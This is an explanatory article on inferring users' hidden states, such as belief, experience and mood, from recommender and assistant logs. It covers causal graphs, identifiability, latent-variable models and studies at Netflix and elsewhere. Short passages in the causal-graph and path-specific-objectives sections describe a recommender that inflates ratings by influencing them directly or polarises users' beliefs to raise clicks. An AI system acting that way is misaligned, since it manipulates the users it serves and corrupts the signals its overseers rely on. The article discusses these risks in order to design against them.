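# Learning hidden user states and their causes from interaction data

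## Drawing the user model and stating the question

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, and conversational assistants choose what to reply to her. Both log what they showed the user and what she did next, such as clicking, watching for forty seconds, giving four stars or typing a complaint. The logs don't record what she thought of the video while watching it, what she believed afterwards, or how she felt for the rest of the evening. Researchers use the term *latent state* for variables like these, which any sensible account of the user would include but nobody records directly.

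Learning latent states from *interaction data* (the formal name for the logs) extends older work to a new scale. Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe, such as political ideology, through the answers and actions that depend on them. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when data can reveal causes. The operators of a large platform need both bodies of work because they want to know what state a user is in and what their own system did to put her there.

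### The inversion problem

Most of these systems learn to predict behaviour, but Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that their builders usually hope for something else. For example, a recommender predicts clicks, but its builders hope to learn what people like.

Their example is a pantry that restocks itself based on a record of what its owner eats. The owner has always bought Doritos in small bags because she finishes whatever bag is open. The pantry's algorithm registers the empty bags and orders bigger ones, then more of them. It predicts what she eats very accurately, but she is close to giving the pantry away.

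A mental state produces behaviour through some process, such as deliberate choice, impulse, habit or fatigue. Inferring the state from the behaviour requires knowing that process and running it in reverse, which is why the task is called "inversion". Kleinberg et al. compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert this time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound in water. Recording more echoes would not supply that knowledge. Similarly, more click data improves predictions of clicks but does not show how clicking relates to liking.

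The claim has limits, and Kleinberg et al. state most of them. A company that wants only engagement has no inversion problem. A different kind of data can also help a good deal. Kleinberg et al. recommend small surveys to learn how behaviour maps to state, and they expect even an imperfect inversion to be useful. The weakest part of the claim is its target, preferences, which they define as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Experience, belief and mood are narrower targets, but they are no easier to infer from a log.

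The pantry example is invented, but Kleinberg et al. also cite an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked, users valued posts by friends of their own race and of other races about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more slowly, did not show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to automatic clicking. That explanation is plausible, and a laboratory experiment with time pressure supports it, but the two algorithms surely differ in more than how carefully people use them.

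It would be natural to blame the profit motive for all this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take that explanation away by modelling a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but sees only their engagement. Each item has some probability *p* of setting off an impulse, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. After each item there is also a probability *q* that she still wants more. Under these rules the average session is

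1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items long. The first term is the number she wants, and the second is the number she watches after she has had enough. Now suppose a redesign doubles the average session from five videos to ten. Perhaps the videos got better and *q* rose from 0.8 to 0.9, with no impulse at work. Or perhaps *q* stayed at 0.8 and *p* went from zero to five sixths, so that she sits through five videos that do nothing for her. A platform that looks only at average session length will celebrate in both cases.

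### A video app and its causal graph

An imaginary video app illustrates the parts of a user model. Every evening the app chooses a user's feed, *A*, which is either an ordinary mix or one heavy with videos about crime in her city. The feed can affect what she experiences, what she believes about the city and her mood afterwards. The logs contain her clicks, ratings and messages.

| Variable | Meaning | In the logs? | Direct causes |
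|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, feed | Ordinary or crime-heavy | Yes | *U* |
| *B*, belief | How dangerous she takes the city to be | No | *A*, *U* |
| *E*, experience | How she finds the videos while they run | No | *A*, *B* |
| *M*, mood | How she feels over the next hours or days | No | *B*, *E*, *U* |
| *C*, clicks | Clicks and watch time | Yes | *A*, *B*, *E* |
| *R*, report | Her star rating or survey answer | Yes | *A*, *E*, *M* |
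| *W*, messages | What she writes in the app | Yes | *B*, *M* |
| *U*, circumstances | For example, a burglary next door | No | None |

The table describes a *causal graph*, which has a dot for each variable and an arrow to it from each of its direct causes. An arrow means that changing the first variable, with the rest held fixed, can change the second. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect. In this graph, the burglary can change her clicks only through the feed or her state of mind. For an assistant, the reply replaces the feed and the user's follow-up replaces the clicks.

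The graph represents a *structural causal model*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a model in which each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and its own random term, and the arrows form no cycles. Because tonight's clicks affect tomorrow's feed, a fuller graph would repeat the pattern for each evening, with arrows running only forward in time.

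The arrow from *A* to *R* is easy to forget. It represents the system's ability to influence a user's rating without changing the experience being rated. After nine grim videos, a user may give a mediocre tenth five stars by comparison. A cheerful prompt ("Enjoying your feed?") may add half a star on its own. If the graph lacks this arrow, every rise in ratings looks like a rise in enjoyment, and a system trained on ratings can raise them by influencing them directly, which is easier than improving the experience.

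Clicks, ratings and messages are *indicators*, observed variables that depend on a latent state and so carry information about it. The links from latent states to indicators make up the *measurement model*, and the causal links among the latent states and the system's actions make up the *structural model*. An indicator rarely identifies a single state. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may reply to a post because it made her angry, or watch a video because she could not resist it.

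An *anchor* is an indicator whose relation to the latent state the modeller knows, or assumes, in advance. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button, assuming that people who press it for a tweet do not value that tweet. Modellers need an anchor or something like it because a statistical model can infer one hidden quantity behind clicks and watch time without identifying what it is. The quantity could be enjoyment or agitation, and the anchor is the basis for interpreting it. Nobody can check the inferred values against *ground truth*, a direct and correct record of the state, because no such record exists for experience, belief or mood.

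### Three questions

*What state is the user in?* Formally, the answer is the probability of each value of *B*, *E* and *M*, given everything in the logs. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) describes a robot that helps an elderly woman with her medication. At the daily check-in, she hesitates and does not mention her pills. She may believe she has taken them, she may have forgotten, or she may be avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the robot keep all three hypotheses, each with a degree of confidence, and ask her. The proposal is conceptual and has no empirical test. Any version of it needs a measurement model, because how much her hesitation should change the robot's confidence in each hypothesis depends on how often people in each state hesitate.

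*What would an action do to that state?* This question is about an *intervention*, written do(*A* = *a*). An intervention replaces the function that normally sets *A* in the structural model with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. The result can differ sharply from what we observe when *A* is set by its usual function.

Suppose the app has 1,000 users and a perfect mood sensor, so it already knows each user's state. A burglary has happened near 200 of them. Of these, 160 look for crime news and end up with the crime-heavy feed, as do 160 of the other 800. Suppose also that the feed has no effect on mood: 60 per cent of the people near a burglary are in a low mood, and 20 per cent of everyone else, whichever feed they have. Among users with the crime-heavy feed, 40 per cent are then in a low mood, against about 22 per cent of the rest. The feed looks harmful only because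 people near a burglary are more likely both to have it and to be in a low mood. The burglary is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. If the app had assigned feeds by coin toss, it would have found 28 per cent in a low mood in both groups.

If the app knew about the burglaries it could do without the coin. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the recipe for a recorded common cause *Z* of *X* and *Y*, when no other exists:

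P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ_z P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*)

The formula averages the rate of low mood across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, the same answer as the coin. The app cannot do this calculation because its logs don't record burglaries.

*How much of an action's effect passes through that state?* A variable that carries an effect from an action to an outcome is a *mediator*. Suppose the average user clicks 10 times on the ordinary feed and 16 times on the crime-heavy one. Some of the extra clicks may come because the videos are gripping, and others because the feed has led her to believe that the city is dangerous and she wants to keep track of it. To separate these, we can ask how often she would click if she watched the crime-heavy feed but believed exactly what she would have believed after the ordinary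 one. If the answer is 12 times, then four of the six extra clicks come through the change in belief and two come through other routes.

The question is hard because no user ever spends an evening in that condition. Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened had things gone otherwise), and argues that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. For example, we cannot tell from sales records alone what doubling the price would do, or from a drug trial how a particular treated patient would have fared untreated. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a later proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that in almost all structural causal models, observational data leave both interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. The user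 model poses a further difficulty because a user's experience, belief and mood are not recorded, unlike the symptoms and prices in Pearl's examples. Even inferring the user's current state, which would otherwise be a question of association, therefore needs assumptions from outside the data.

### Why a designer would ask about routes

The split between the two clicks and the four matters when deciding what to reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender whose designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, and are happy for clicks to rise as a result. The designers do not want it to polarise the user's opinions so that she clicks more predictably. Both routes increase clicks, so a reward for total clicks encourages both.

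Few designers would want to solve this by deciding which beliefs the user ought to have and rewarding the system for producing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, and suggests political beliefs as an example. Penalising every change in belief would not work either, since a user who watches a good documentary should come away believing something new.

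Farquhar and colleagues propose instead to reward the system only for effects that do not run through the delicate state. In the video app, the system would get credit for two extra clicks and none for the other four. It would then gain nothing by frightening people, although it might still frighten them as a side effect of showing gripping videos. The designer can choose to reward effects that run through other states. In a simulated recommender taken from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, they exclude effects that run through the user's preferences but allow those that run through her loyalty to the service, reasoning that a good service may properly earn loyalty. The scheme depends on knowing, at least approximately, how many clicks come through each route.

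### Identification and estimation

An analyst can fail to answer any of these questions because of a problem with identification or with estimation, and the two have largely different remedies. Manski, in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates them by imagining a sample of unlimited size. *Identification* concerns what the analyst could conclude from such a sample and the stated assumptions, and a quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with both. *Estimation* concerns how close a finite sample brings her to that value. Identification comes first because it sets an upper limit on what she can learn from finite data (Manski 2025, *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*).

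Suppose the app randomly assigns half its users a new feed, and their ratings average 4.0 stars, compared with 3.6 for the others. With a hundred users in each group and ratings that vary by about one star, the gap of 0.4 is uncertain by nearly 0.3 either way. This is an estimation problem, and ten million users per group would shrink the uncertainty to less than a thousandth of a star. Whether the new feed made the videos more enjoyable or only made people more generous with their stars is an identification problem. The arrow through experience and the one straight from feed to report can each produce a gap of exactly 0.4, so collecting more ratings can't distinguish between them.

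Assumptions can close such a gap. If the analyst assumes that the feed never affects ratings directly, the whole 0.4 must have come through the user's state. But she cannot always use data to test her assumptions. Pearl notes that, in his own method for adjusting for a recorded common cause, the graph has no testable implications when arrows join all three variables, and the answer depends entirely on the assumption that *Z* is the only common cause. An analyst who adjusts for age but doesn't know about the burglaries will still get a number from the formula, and she cannot tell from those three columns of data that it is wrong.

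## Checking what the logs alone determine

An analyst can often tell before collecting any data whether the logs could determine her model. She counts the quantities she could calculate from the logs with unlimited users, counts the unknowns in the model, and compares the totals.

In a simplified version of the video app, mood is the only hidden state and is either good or low. Each evening the logs record whether the user clicked the top video and whether she gave a high rating. The model has five unknowns: the share of users in a good mood, and the click rate and high-rating rate in each mood. The logs provide only three numbers: the share of users who click, the share who rate highly and the share who do both. Every other figure, such as the share who click without rating highly, follows by subtraction.

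### Two indicators and three

With five unknowns and three numbers, very different models can fit the same data perfectly.

| | Half in a good mood | One fifth in a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, good / low mood | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| High-rating rate, good / low mood | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| Share who click | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share who rate highly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share who do both | 0.34 | 0.34 |

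The 0.34 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 for the half-and-half model and 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 for the one-fifth model. Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the two indicators are *independent given the state*, meaning that among users in the same mood, those who click are as likely as the rest to rate highly.

Models that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*, and no number of extra users will help to choose between them. These two still give different probabilities for an individual user's mood. If a user clicks and rates highly, she is in a good mood with probability 0.82 under the half-and-half model and 0.53 under the one-fifth model.

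If the logs also record whether a user writes a comment, the model has two more unknowns, for a total of seven. The data provide four more numbers, also for a total of seven: three shares for single actions, three for pairs and one for all three actions together. Suppose that the comment rates are 0.6 and 0.2 in the half-and-half model and 0.8 and 0.3 in the one-fifth model. Both models then give the same share of commenters, 0.4, and the same share for each pair of actions. But 18 per cent of users do all three things under the half-and-half model, against 19.2 per cent under the one-fifth model, so the logs are enough to distinguish the two models.

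The general solution takes a few lines of algebra. Let π be the share of users in a good mood, and let Δ be the amount by which good mood raises the rate of an action. The covariance of clicks and ratings is the share who do both minus the product of the separate shares, and it equals

π(1 − π) Δ_click Δ_rating

The other two pairs have covariances of the same form. For the three actions together, take each user's deviation from the average on each action, multiply the three deviations, and average the products over all users. The result, *T*, equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) Δ_click Δ_rating Δ_comment. Squaring *T* and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every Δ:

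*T*² / (product of the three covariances) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

The analyst can compute the left-hand side from the logs. It is 0 when half the users are in a good mood and 2.25 when a fifth of them are. Once she knows π, she can compute the Δs from the covariances and the rates from the averages.

A value of 2.25 also fits a good-mood share of four fifths. An analyst who calls the good mood "low" and swaps the rates gets a model with the same predictions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this "label swapping" and treat it as harmless because it changes only the names of the groups. An analyst can rule it out by convention, as Gu (2022) does in *Blessing of Dependence* by requiring that having the hidden trait always raises the probability of a positive response.

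The three-indicator result has exceptions. If mood has no effect on comments, the division above fails and only two indicators are useful. Allman and colleagues use Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables to show that such exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter values, a result they call *generic identifiability*. This result assumes unlimited data. With real data, values close to these exceptions can also make models hard to tell apart. Among 1,000 users, the two models in the example predict that 180 and 192 people do all three things, and chance alone moves that count by about 12. With 100,000 users, the predictions are 18,000 and 19,200, and chance moves the count by only about 120.

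Counting can also mislead. Allman and colleagues recount a case, due to Goodman, with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no indicators. The data supply 15 numbers and the model has 14 unknowns, so it seems to have one number to spare. Yet the distributions that the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, and infinitely many sets of values fit equally well. Kruskal's condition is a safer guide. For *r* hidden groups and three indicators with *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ possible values, it guarantees generic uniqueness when

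min(*k*₁, *r*) + min(*k*₂, *r*) + min(*k*₃, *r*) ≥ 2*r* + 2

With two moods and three yes-or-no indicators, both sides of the condition equal 6. An analyst with more than three indicators can merge some of them to get three. Goodman's four indicators then become one with four values and two with two values each. With three hidden states, their sum is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, but the condition requires 8. Adding a fifth yes-or-no indicator would be enough to meet it.

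### Graded indicators

For indicators with many values, such as minutes watched or the number of likes in a week, the traditional model is the *linear factor*:

*x*_j = λ_j *f* + *e*_j

Here *f* is the hidden state, *x*_j is an indicator, and the *loading* λ_j is the strength of the link between them. The noise *e*_j is unrelated to the state and to the noise in the other indicators. If the analyst rescales *f* and every indicator to have variance 1, the correlation between any two indicators is the product of their loadings. Three indicators therefore give three products, which she can solve:

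λ₁² = ρ₁₂ ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

Suppose that clicks correlate with watch time at 0.48 and with likes at 0.40, and that watch time correlates with likes at 0.30. The loading of clicks is then the square root of 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30, which is 0.8. The same method gives 0.6 for watch time and 0.5 for likes. If the analyst had only clicks and watch time, their loadings could be 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.96 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.48. As with label swapping, reversing the sign of *f* and of every loading changes nothing in the data.

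Two indicators per state can be enough if several states are related. Suppose mood and belief have two indicators each, and worried users tend to be in a low mood. An indicator of belief then correlates with each indicator of mood in proportion to the mood indicator's loading. The ratio of these two correlations gives the ratio of the mood loadings, and the correlation between the mood indicators gives their product, so the analyst can find both loadings. Gu notes this long-known rule for Gaussian factors, where each variable follows a bell curve, and proves the equivalent for two-valued states. With exactly two indicators each, the model is identifiable only if the states are dependent. The analyst can check this by testing whether the indicators of different states are related.

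Gu's theorem requires every indicator to depend on only one state. If each indicator may depend on both mood and belief, and the states are Gaussian, the data may not determine the states uniquely. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews this old problem. When the states are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, plotting each user as a point with the two states as axes gives a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation of the axes. An analyst could therefore replace mood and belief with their rescaled sum and difference and fit the data just as well.

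The problem disappears if the states are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the analyst can look for the combinations of indicators that are least Gaussian. This method, called *independent component analysis* (ICA), recovers the original states up to their order, sign and scale.

### Independence and the missing name

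Clicks, likes and watch time often come from the same few seconds on the same screen. A user has to click a video to watch it, and the app may show the like button only at the end, so people who stop early never see it. A famous presenter raises all three numbers whatever the viewer's mood. In the fuller graph of the app, what a user experiences while watching affects both her clicks and her rating, so clicks and ratings would stay related even among users in identical moods.

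Such links can distort the estimated loadings without worsening the model's fit. Suppose that the true loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as before, but that the need to click before watching adds 0.20 to the correlation between clicks and watch time. The formula now gives 0.95, 0.71 and 0.42, which makes clicks look like a nearly perfect measure of the hidden state. All three values are plausible, and the model fits the data exactly, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth indicator would add three correlations but only one loading, so the model's fit could then be tested. It helps most if it comes from another occasion, since a fourth indicator from the same screen may share the same unwanted links.

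Even if independence holds, the analyst needs an anchor before she can call the state mood. The numbers in the two-valued example would be the same if she replaced "in a good mood" with "has a free evening", since people with a free evening may also click, rate and comment more. In the medical uses that Gu describes, the state's name comes from the measurements because each of several tests detects a particular pathogen, but nobody designed clicks to detect mood.

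### Continuous states and flexible models

Mood probably has more than two levels, and its effect on behaviour may not be linear. Modern methods often use a neural network to represent the link from hidden states to indicators, which makes the model more realistic but identification much harder.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti give a simple example of a model whose parameters can't be uniquely determined from data. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses is enough to determine either value. The same problem arises with a user who clicks whenever her interest exceeds some threshold.

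*Nonlinear ICA* is the general problem of recovering a list of independent hidden states *s* from observed variables *x* = *f*(*s*), where *f* is an unknown, smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone is not enough to recover *s*, using a construction that works for any two observed variables.

An analyst with logs of clicks and watch time can compute each user's watch-time percentile among users with the same number of clicks. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every number of clicks, so it is independent of clicks. Clicks and the percentile together determine watch time exactly. The analyst could therefore call clicks one hidden state and the percentile the other, and her model would satisfy every requirement. She could start from watch time instead and get a different model that fits equally well.

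One remedy is an *auxiliary variable*, a recorded variable that shifts the hidden states. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the states are independent once this variable is known. For *n* states, their theorem requires at least 2*n* + 1 values of the auxiliary variable that change the states' distributions in sufficiently different ways. Their method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of *x* and the auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary value has been shuffled. With unlimited data, each of the network's internal features is an invertible function of a different hidden state. In the simplest cases, such as when the auxiliary variable only moves the mean of a bell curve, the features are instead linear mixtures of the states' transformed values, which ordinary ICA may be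 able to separate.

The auxiliary variable must affect the indicators only through the hidden states, which rules out both the day of the week and the choice of feed. The day of the week has exactly the seven values required for three hidden states, but people watch longer on Saturdays partly because they don't have to get up for work. The feed affects clicks and ratings directly, although the app's control over it makes it the more appealing candidate.

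Another remedy is sparsity, which needs no auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that every hidden state has a set of indicators whose only shared hidden cause is that state. If the true model has few links, mixing the states generally adds links, so the analyst looks for the model with the fewest links that fits the data. Under further technical conditions, this recovers the states up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each.

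The video app has the right pattern of links. Ratings depend on experience and mood, messages on belief and mood, and clicks on belief and experience, so each pair of indicators has exactly one hidden state in common. But Zheng and colleagues also require the hidden states to be independent of each other, and the app's graph has arrows from belief to experience and from both to mood. Their main theorem also assumes that the indicators determine the states exactly, without noise, and a few clicks and a star rating are unlikely to do that.

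Even if all the conditions hold, the remaining transformation can stretch, squeeze or flip the mood scale. It preserves the order of users, apart from a possible reversal, but it can change which feed has the higher average mood. For example, suppose two users both have a mood of 5 with the ordinary feed, and moods of 2 and 7 with the crime-heavy one. The crime-heavy feed lowers their average from 5 to 4.5. Squaring every value preserves the order, but the same feed then raises the average from 25 to 26.5. Because the data do not determine which scale is right, they cannot be used to tell whether the feed does harm on average.

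These theorems also assume unlimited data, and less is known about how much is enough in practice. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of states and shrinks as the auxiliary variable becomes more informative. Simulations matched both predictions, but not a third, that error falls as the sample size to the power −0.5. In one configuration, which Jiang reports as progress, the power was −0.0014, so more data barely reduced the error. Jiang attributes this to the training of the networks rather than the theory, but anyone trying to fix a poor fit by collecting more logs would have the same problem.

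### Hidden Markov models of activity

Logs have an advantage over a questionnaire because they track the same person for months. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that each day's records depend on that day's hidden state, and that tomorrow's state depends on the past only through today's. Given today's state, the records from before today, from today and from after today are then independent of each other, so they can serve as the three indicators of the earlier argument. Allman and colleagues use Kruskal's theorem to show that such models are generically identifiable. With five hidden states and a daily record that can take at least five values, Kruskal's sum is 15, above the 12 required.

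In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) apply such a model at Netflix to what they call user moods. The records show whether a member was active each day, whether she started, continued, finished or rewatched something, and for how long. These measures are relative to her own recent habits. They fitted the model to 180 days of history from a tenth of the roughly 24 million users in an experiment, and used the other nine tenths to estimate the effects of three new versions of the recommender.

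The model gives only the probability that a user is in each state, so the researchers estimate effects from those probabilities. Suppose there are two states, and a new recommender adds an average of 1.6 active days for users with an 80 per cent chance of being in a "discovery" state and 0.6 for users with a 30 per cent chance. If the effect depends only on the state, the gain must be 2 days in the discovery state and none in the other. Assigning each user to the most likely state would instead give estimates of 1.6 and 0.6 days. In a simulation with three states whose true effects were −1, 0 and 1, and a signal that was right 60 per cent of the time, this assignment method had a typical error of 0.49, compared with 0.035 for the calculation from probabilities.

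At Netflix, the new recommenders significantly increased activity among users in the "continuation-heavy" and "broad-engagement" states. The evidence of benefit was weak for users who were mostly inactive, had low activity or mainly rewatched old favourites. The state names describe only what people did. Someone in the rewatching state might be content, tired or ill, and Lan and colleagues have no measurement that distinguishes these cases.

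Their theory also requires the correct number of states. With the wrong number, the estimated effects are weighted sums of the true ones. They chose five because the improvement in predicting held-out data fell from 0.0072 per observed day for the fifth state to 0.0018 for the sixth. But the seventh state added another 0.0020, so the data do not show a natural cutoff at five.

The Markov assumption can fail when people watch a television series. Someone four episodes into a ten-episode season is likely to watch tomorrow and the day after whatever her mood, because she wants to know how it ends. Her records on different days therefore stay related even after we account for her state. A hidden Markov model can reproduce this pattern by adding a state for people in the middle of a series, which the analyst may then mistake for a state of mind.

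### Inferring value from return visits

The first section described a model in which session length cannot separate what a user wants from what she watches on impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues use the times at which she returns instead. They assume that a session full of irresistible but worthless videos produces a brief urge to return, whereas a valuable session has a lasting effect. The title refers to a distinction from popular psychology, where System 1 is fast and impulsive and System 2 is slow and deliberate.

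In their model, the rate at which a user visits at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))]

where the sum runs over her earlier visits at times *t*′. This is a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. The constant μ is her basic rate of visiting. Each session triggers an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value, and these numbers depend on how well the videos in that session match her impulsive tastes and her considered ones. The rates β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the two influences fade, with β₁ larger. In the main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive influence has fallen to 2 per cent of its starting value and the other to 37 per cent.

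A curve that is the sum of two exponentials with different rates can be split into those exponentials in only one way. Agarwal and colleagues use this fact to prove that visit times identify both sets of tastes, provided that every item has a known description and the sessions vary enough. The proof also requires that the items on offer not depend on when the user visited before. This condition is harder to meet because most recommenders learn from past visits. For example, an app that shows returning users what they missed violates it.

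All the tests used simulated users who behaved according to the model. When impulsive and considered tastes were even slightly opposed, ranking videos by engagement gave users roughly half the achievable value, while ranking by the recovered tastes gave them the maximum. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from the same simulated user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people share the same tastes.

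The method cannot separate the two influences when they fade at the same rate. If both rates equal β, the bracket becomes (α₁ + α₂)βe^(−β(*t* − *t*′)), which depends only on the sum of the two effects. In simulations with equal rates, the error in both sets of tastes was very high.

Habit can produce a worse failure. Suppose a user opens the video app every morning with her coffee, long after she stopped getting anything out of it. If recent sessions strengthen the habit and it fades slowly, the model will count the habit's influence as value, because it identifies value only by how long an influence lasts. The model can also make the opposite mistake, since a user who finds a video that shows her how to fix a dripping tap may have no reason to return for months. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addictive use from their model and concede that people may keep returning when their goals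 are not being met. They cite evidence that value and retention go together on average, which supports using return visits as a rough guide but does not establish whether a particular user's visits reflect value.

### Inferring satisfaction from choices

*MTRec* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that users choose their actions to maximise their total satisfaction over time. It calls the satisfaction from each action a "mental reward" and estimates it by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour a sensible way of pursuing them. Later behaviour can inform these estimates. For example, if someone clicks a misleading headline, dislikes the article and then avoids similar ones, the avoidance is evidence that the click was a mistake. MTRec estimates the rewards as a distribution rather than a single number, and uses them to supplement clicks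 when training the recommender.

In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, adding the mental reward raised the average click rate of one recommender from 0.54 to 0.68 and of another from 0.71 to 0.91. In a week-long test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent. But the method was meant to improve on clicks and viewing time as measures. The rise in viewing time could come from better videos or from videos that are harder to stop watching, as in the session-length example earlier.

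Choices also don't determine how satisfied a user is. In the basic form of the method, the probability of an action is proportional to e^*Q*, where *Q* is the action's long-run value to the user. If clicking has a value of 2 and skipping has a value of 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time. If the values are −3 and −4, she still clicks 73 per cent of the time, although both options are now bad for her. *MTRec* picks one answer by penalizing large rewards, which makes the calculation easier but adds no information about how she feels.

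Its developers acknowledge that the rewards are almost impossible to evaluate directly without true labels, and offer indirect evidence. The estimated reward falls over the first ten steps of a sequence of purchases, which they attribute to users getting tired. Many actions that users took also received a low estimated reward, which the developers interpret as a mismatch between behaviour and preference. Both interpretations are possible, but errors in the model could produce the same low values.

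The central assumption fails for users who act against their own interests. For example, a user may watch one crime video after another because each makes her more anxious about the city and less able to stop. She then seeks out similar videos, whereas the disappointed news reader avoids them. Inverse reinforcement learning would explain her behaviour by assigning those videos a high reward, and a recommender trained on that reward would show her more of them.

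## Separating a user's beliefs from the user's circumstances

A user who opens a crime channel every evening may live on a street with frequent burglaries, or she may live on a quiet street and wrongly believe it is dangerous. The difference matters because more crime news would inform the first user but might only frighten the second. But Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, under some conditions, no number of recorded choices is enough to distinguish two such users.

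### A user who learns by trial

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option has a fixed probability of giving a reward, which she has to learn by trying. Suppose the video app offers four local channels, and a video is rewarding if it contains something useful about her own neighbourhood. The reward probabilities are part of her circumstances, since how useful a channel is may depend on which street she lives on.

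After each video, the user decides whether it was useful, but she may miss a useful warning or mistake an empty rumour for one. She doesn't know she makes these mistakes, and she updates her beliefs correctly on what she thinks she saw. The app records only which channel she opened.

She chooses by *Thompson sampling*, a standard rule for balancing exploration against sticking with what works. For each channel, she holds a range of plausible payoff rates, some more probable than others. Before each choice, she draws one rate at random from each range and opens the channel with the highest draw. A channel she hardly knows has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As the ranges narrow, she settles on the channel that seems best to her.

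Biechy and colleagues study two kinds of bias. In the simpler kind, *static* bias, a user's mistakes do not depend on what she already believes. She perceives a success with probability *u* after a real success and with probability *v* after a failure. An unbiased user has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.

### The unbiased twin

If a channel pays off with probability μ, a user with a static bias can perceive a success in two ways. The video was useful and she noticed, which has probability *u*μ, or it was useless and she misjudged it, which has probability *v*(1 − μ). Her perceived payoff rate is therefore

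ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

A second user has no bias, but lives where the channels actually pay off at the rates ν. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to open any given channel on the first evening. Whichever channel they open, each perceives a success with probability ν. They therefore start the second evening with the same possible beliefs, in the same proportions, and the same argument applies to every later evening. Every sequence of choices is equally probable for both users, so they are observationally equivalent, like the two models of mood in the previous section.

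The first two columns of rates below come from a case that Biechy and colleagues simulated. The last column gives the rates for the same channels under a more extreme bias.

| Channel | Real payoff rate | Perceived, *u* = 0.75, *v* = 0.15 | Perceived, *u* = 0.30, *v* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.625 |

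Biechy and colleagues generated 10,000 choice histories of up to 800 choices for each kind of user, then trained classifiers to distinguish the biased users from their twins. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003, no better than chance, and the best possible statistical rule did no better. An observer who initially gives the user an even chance of being biased will still do so after 800 choices.

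The milder bias doesn't change how the user ranks the channels. Both users end up on channel 3, so an app that offers more of it serves either of them well, even if its estimate of the channel's usefulness is wrong. With the more extreme bias, the user settles on channel 1, the least useful of the four, and the app would infer that it suits her best. Biechy and colleagues tested a bias that reverses the order in this way, and the classifiers again did no better than chance.

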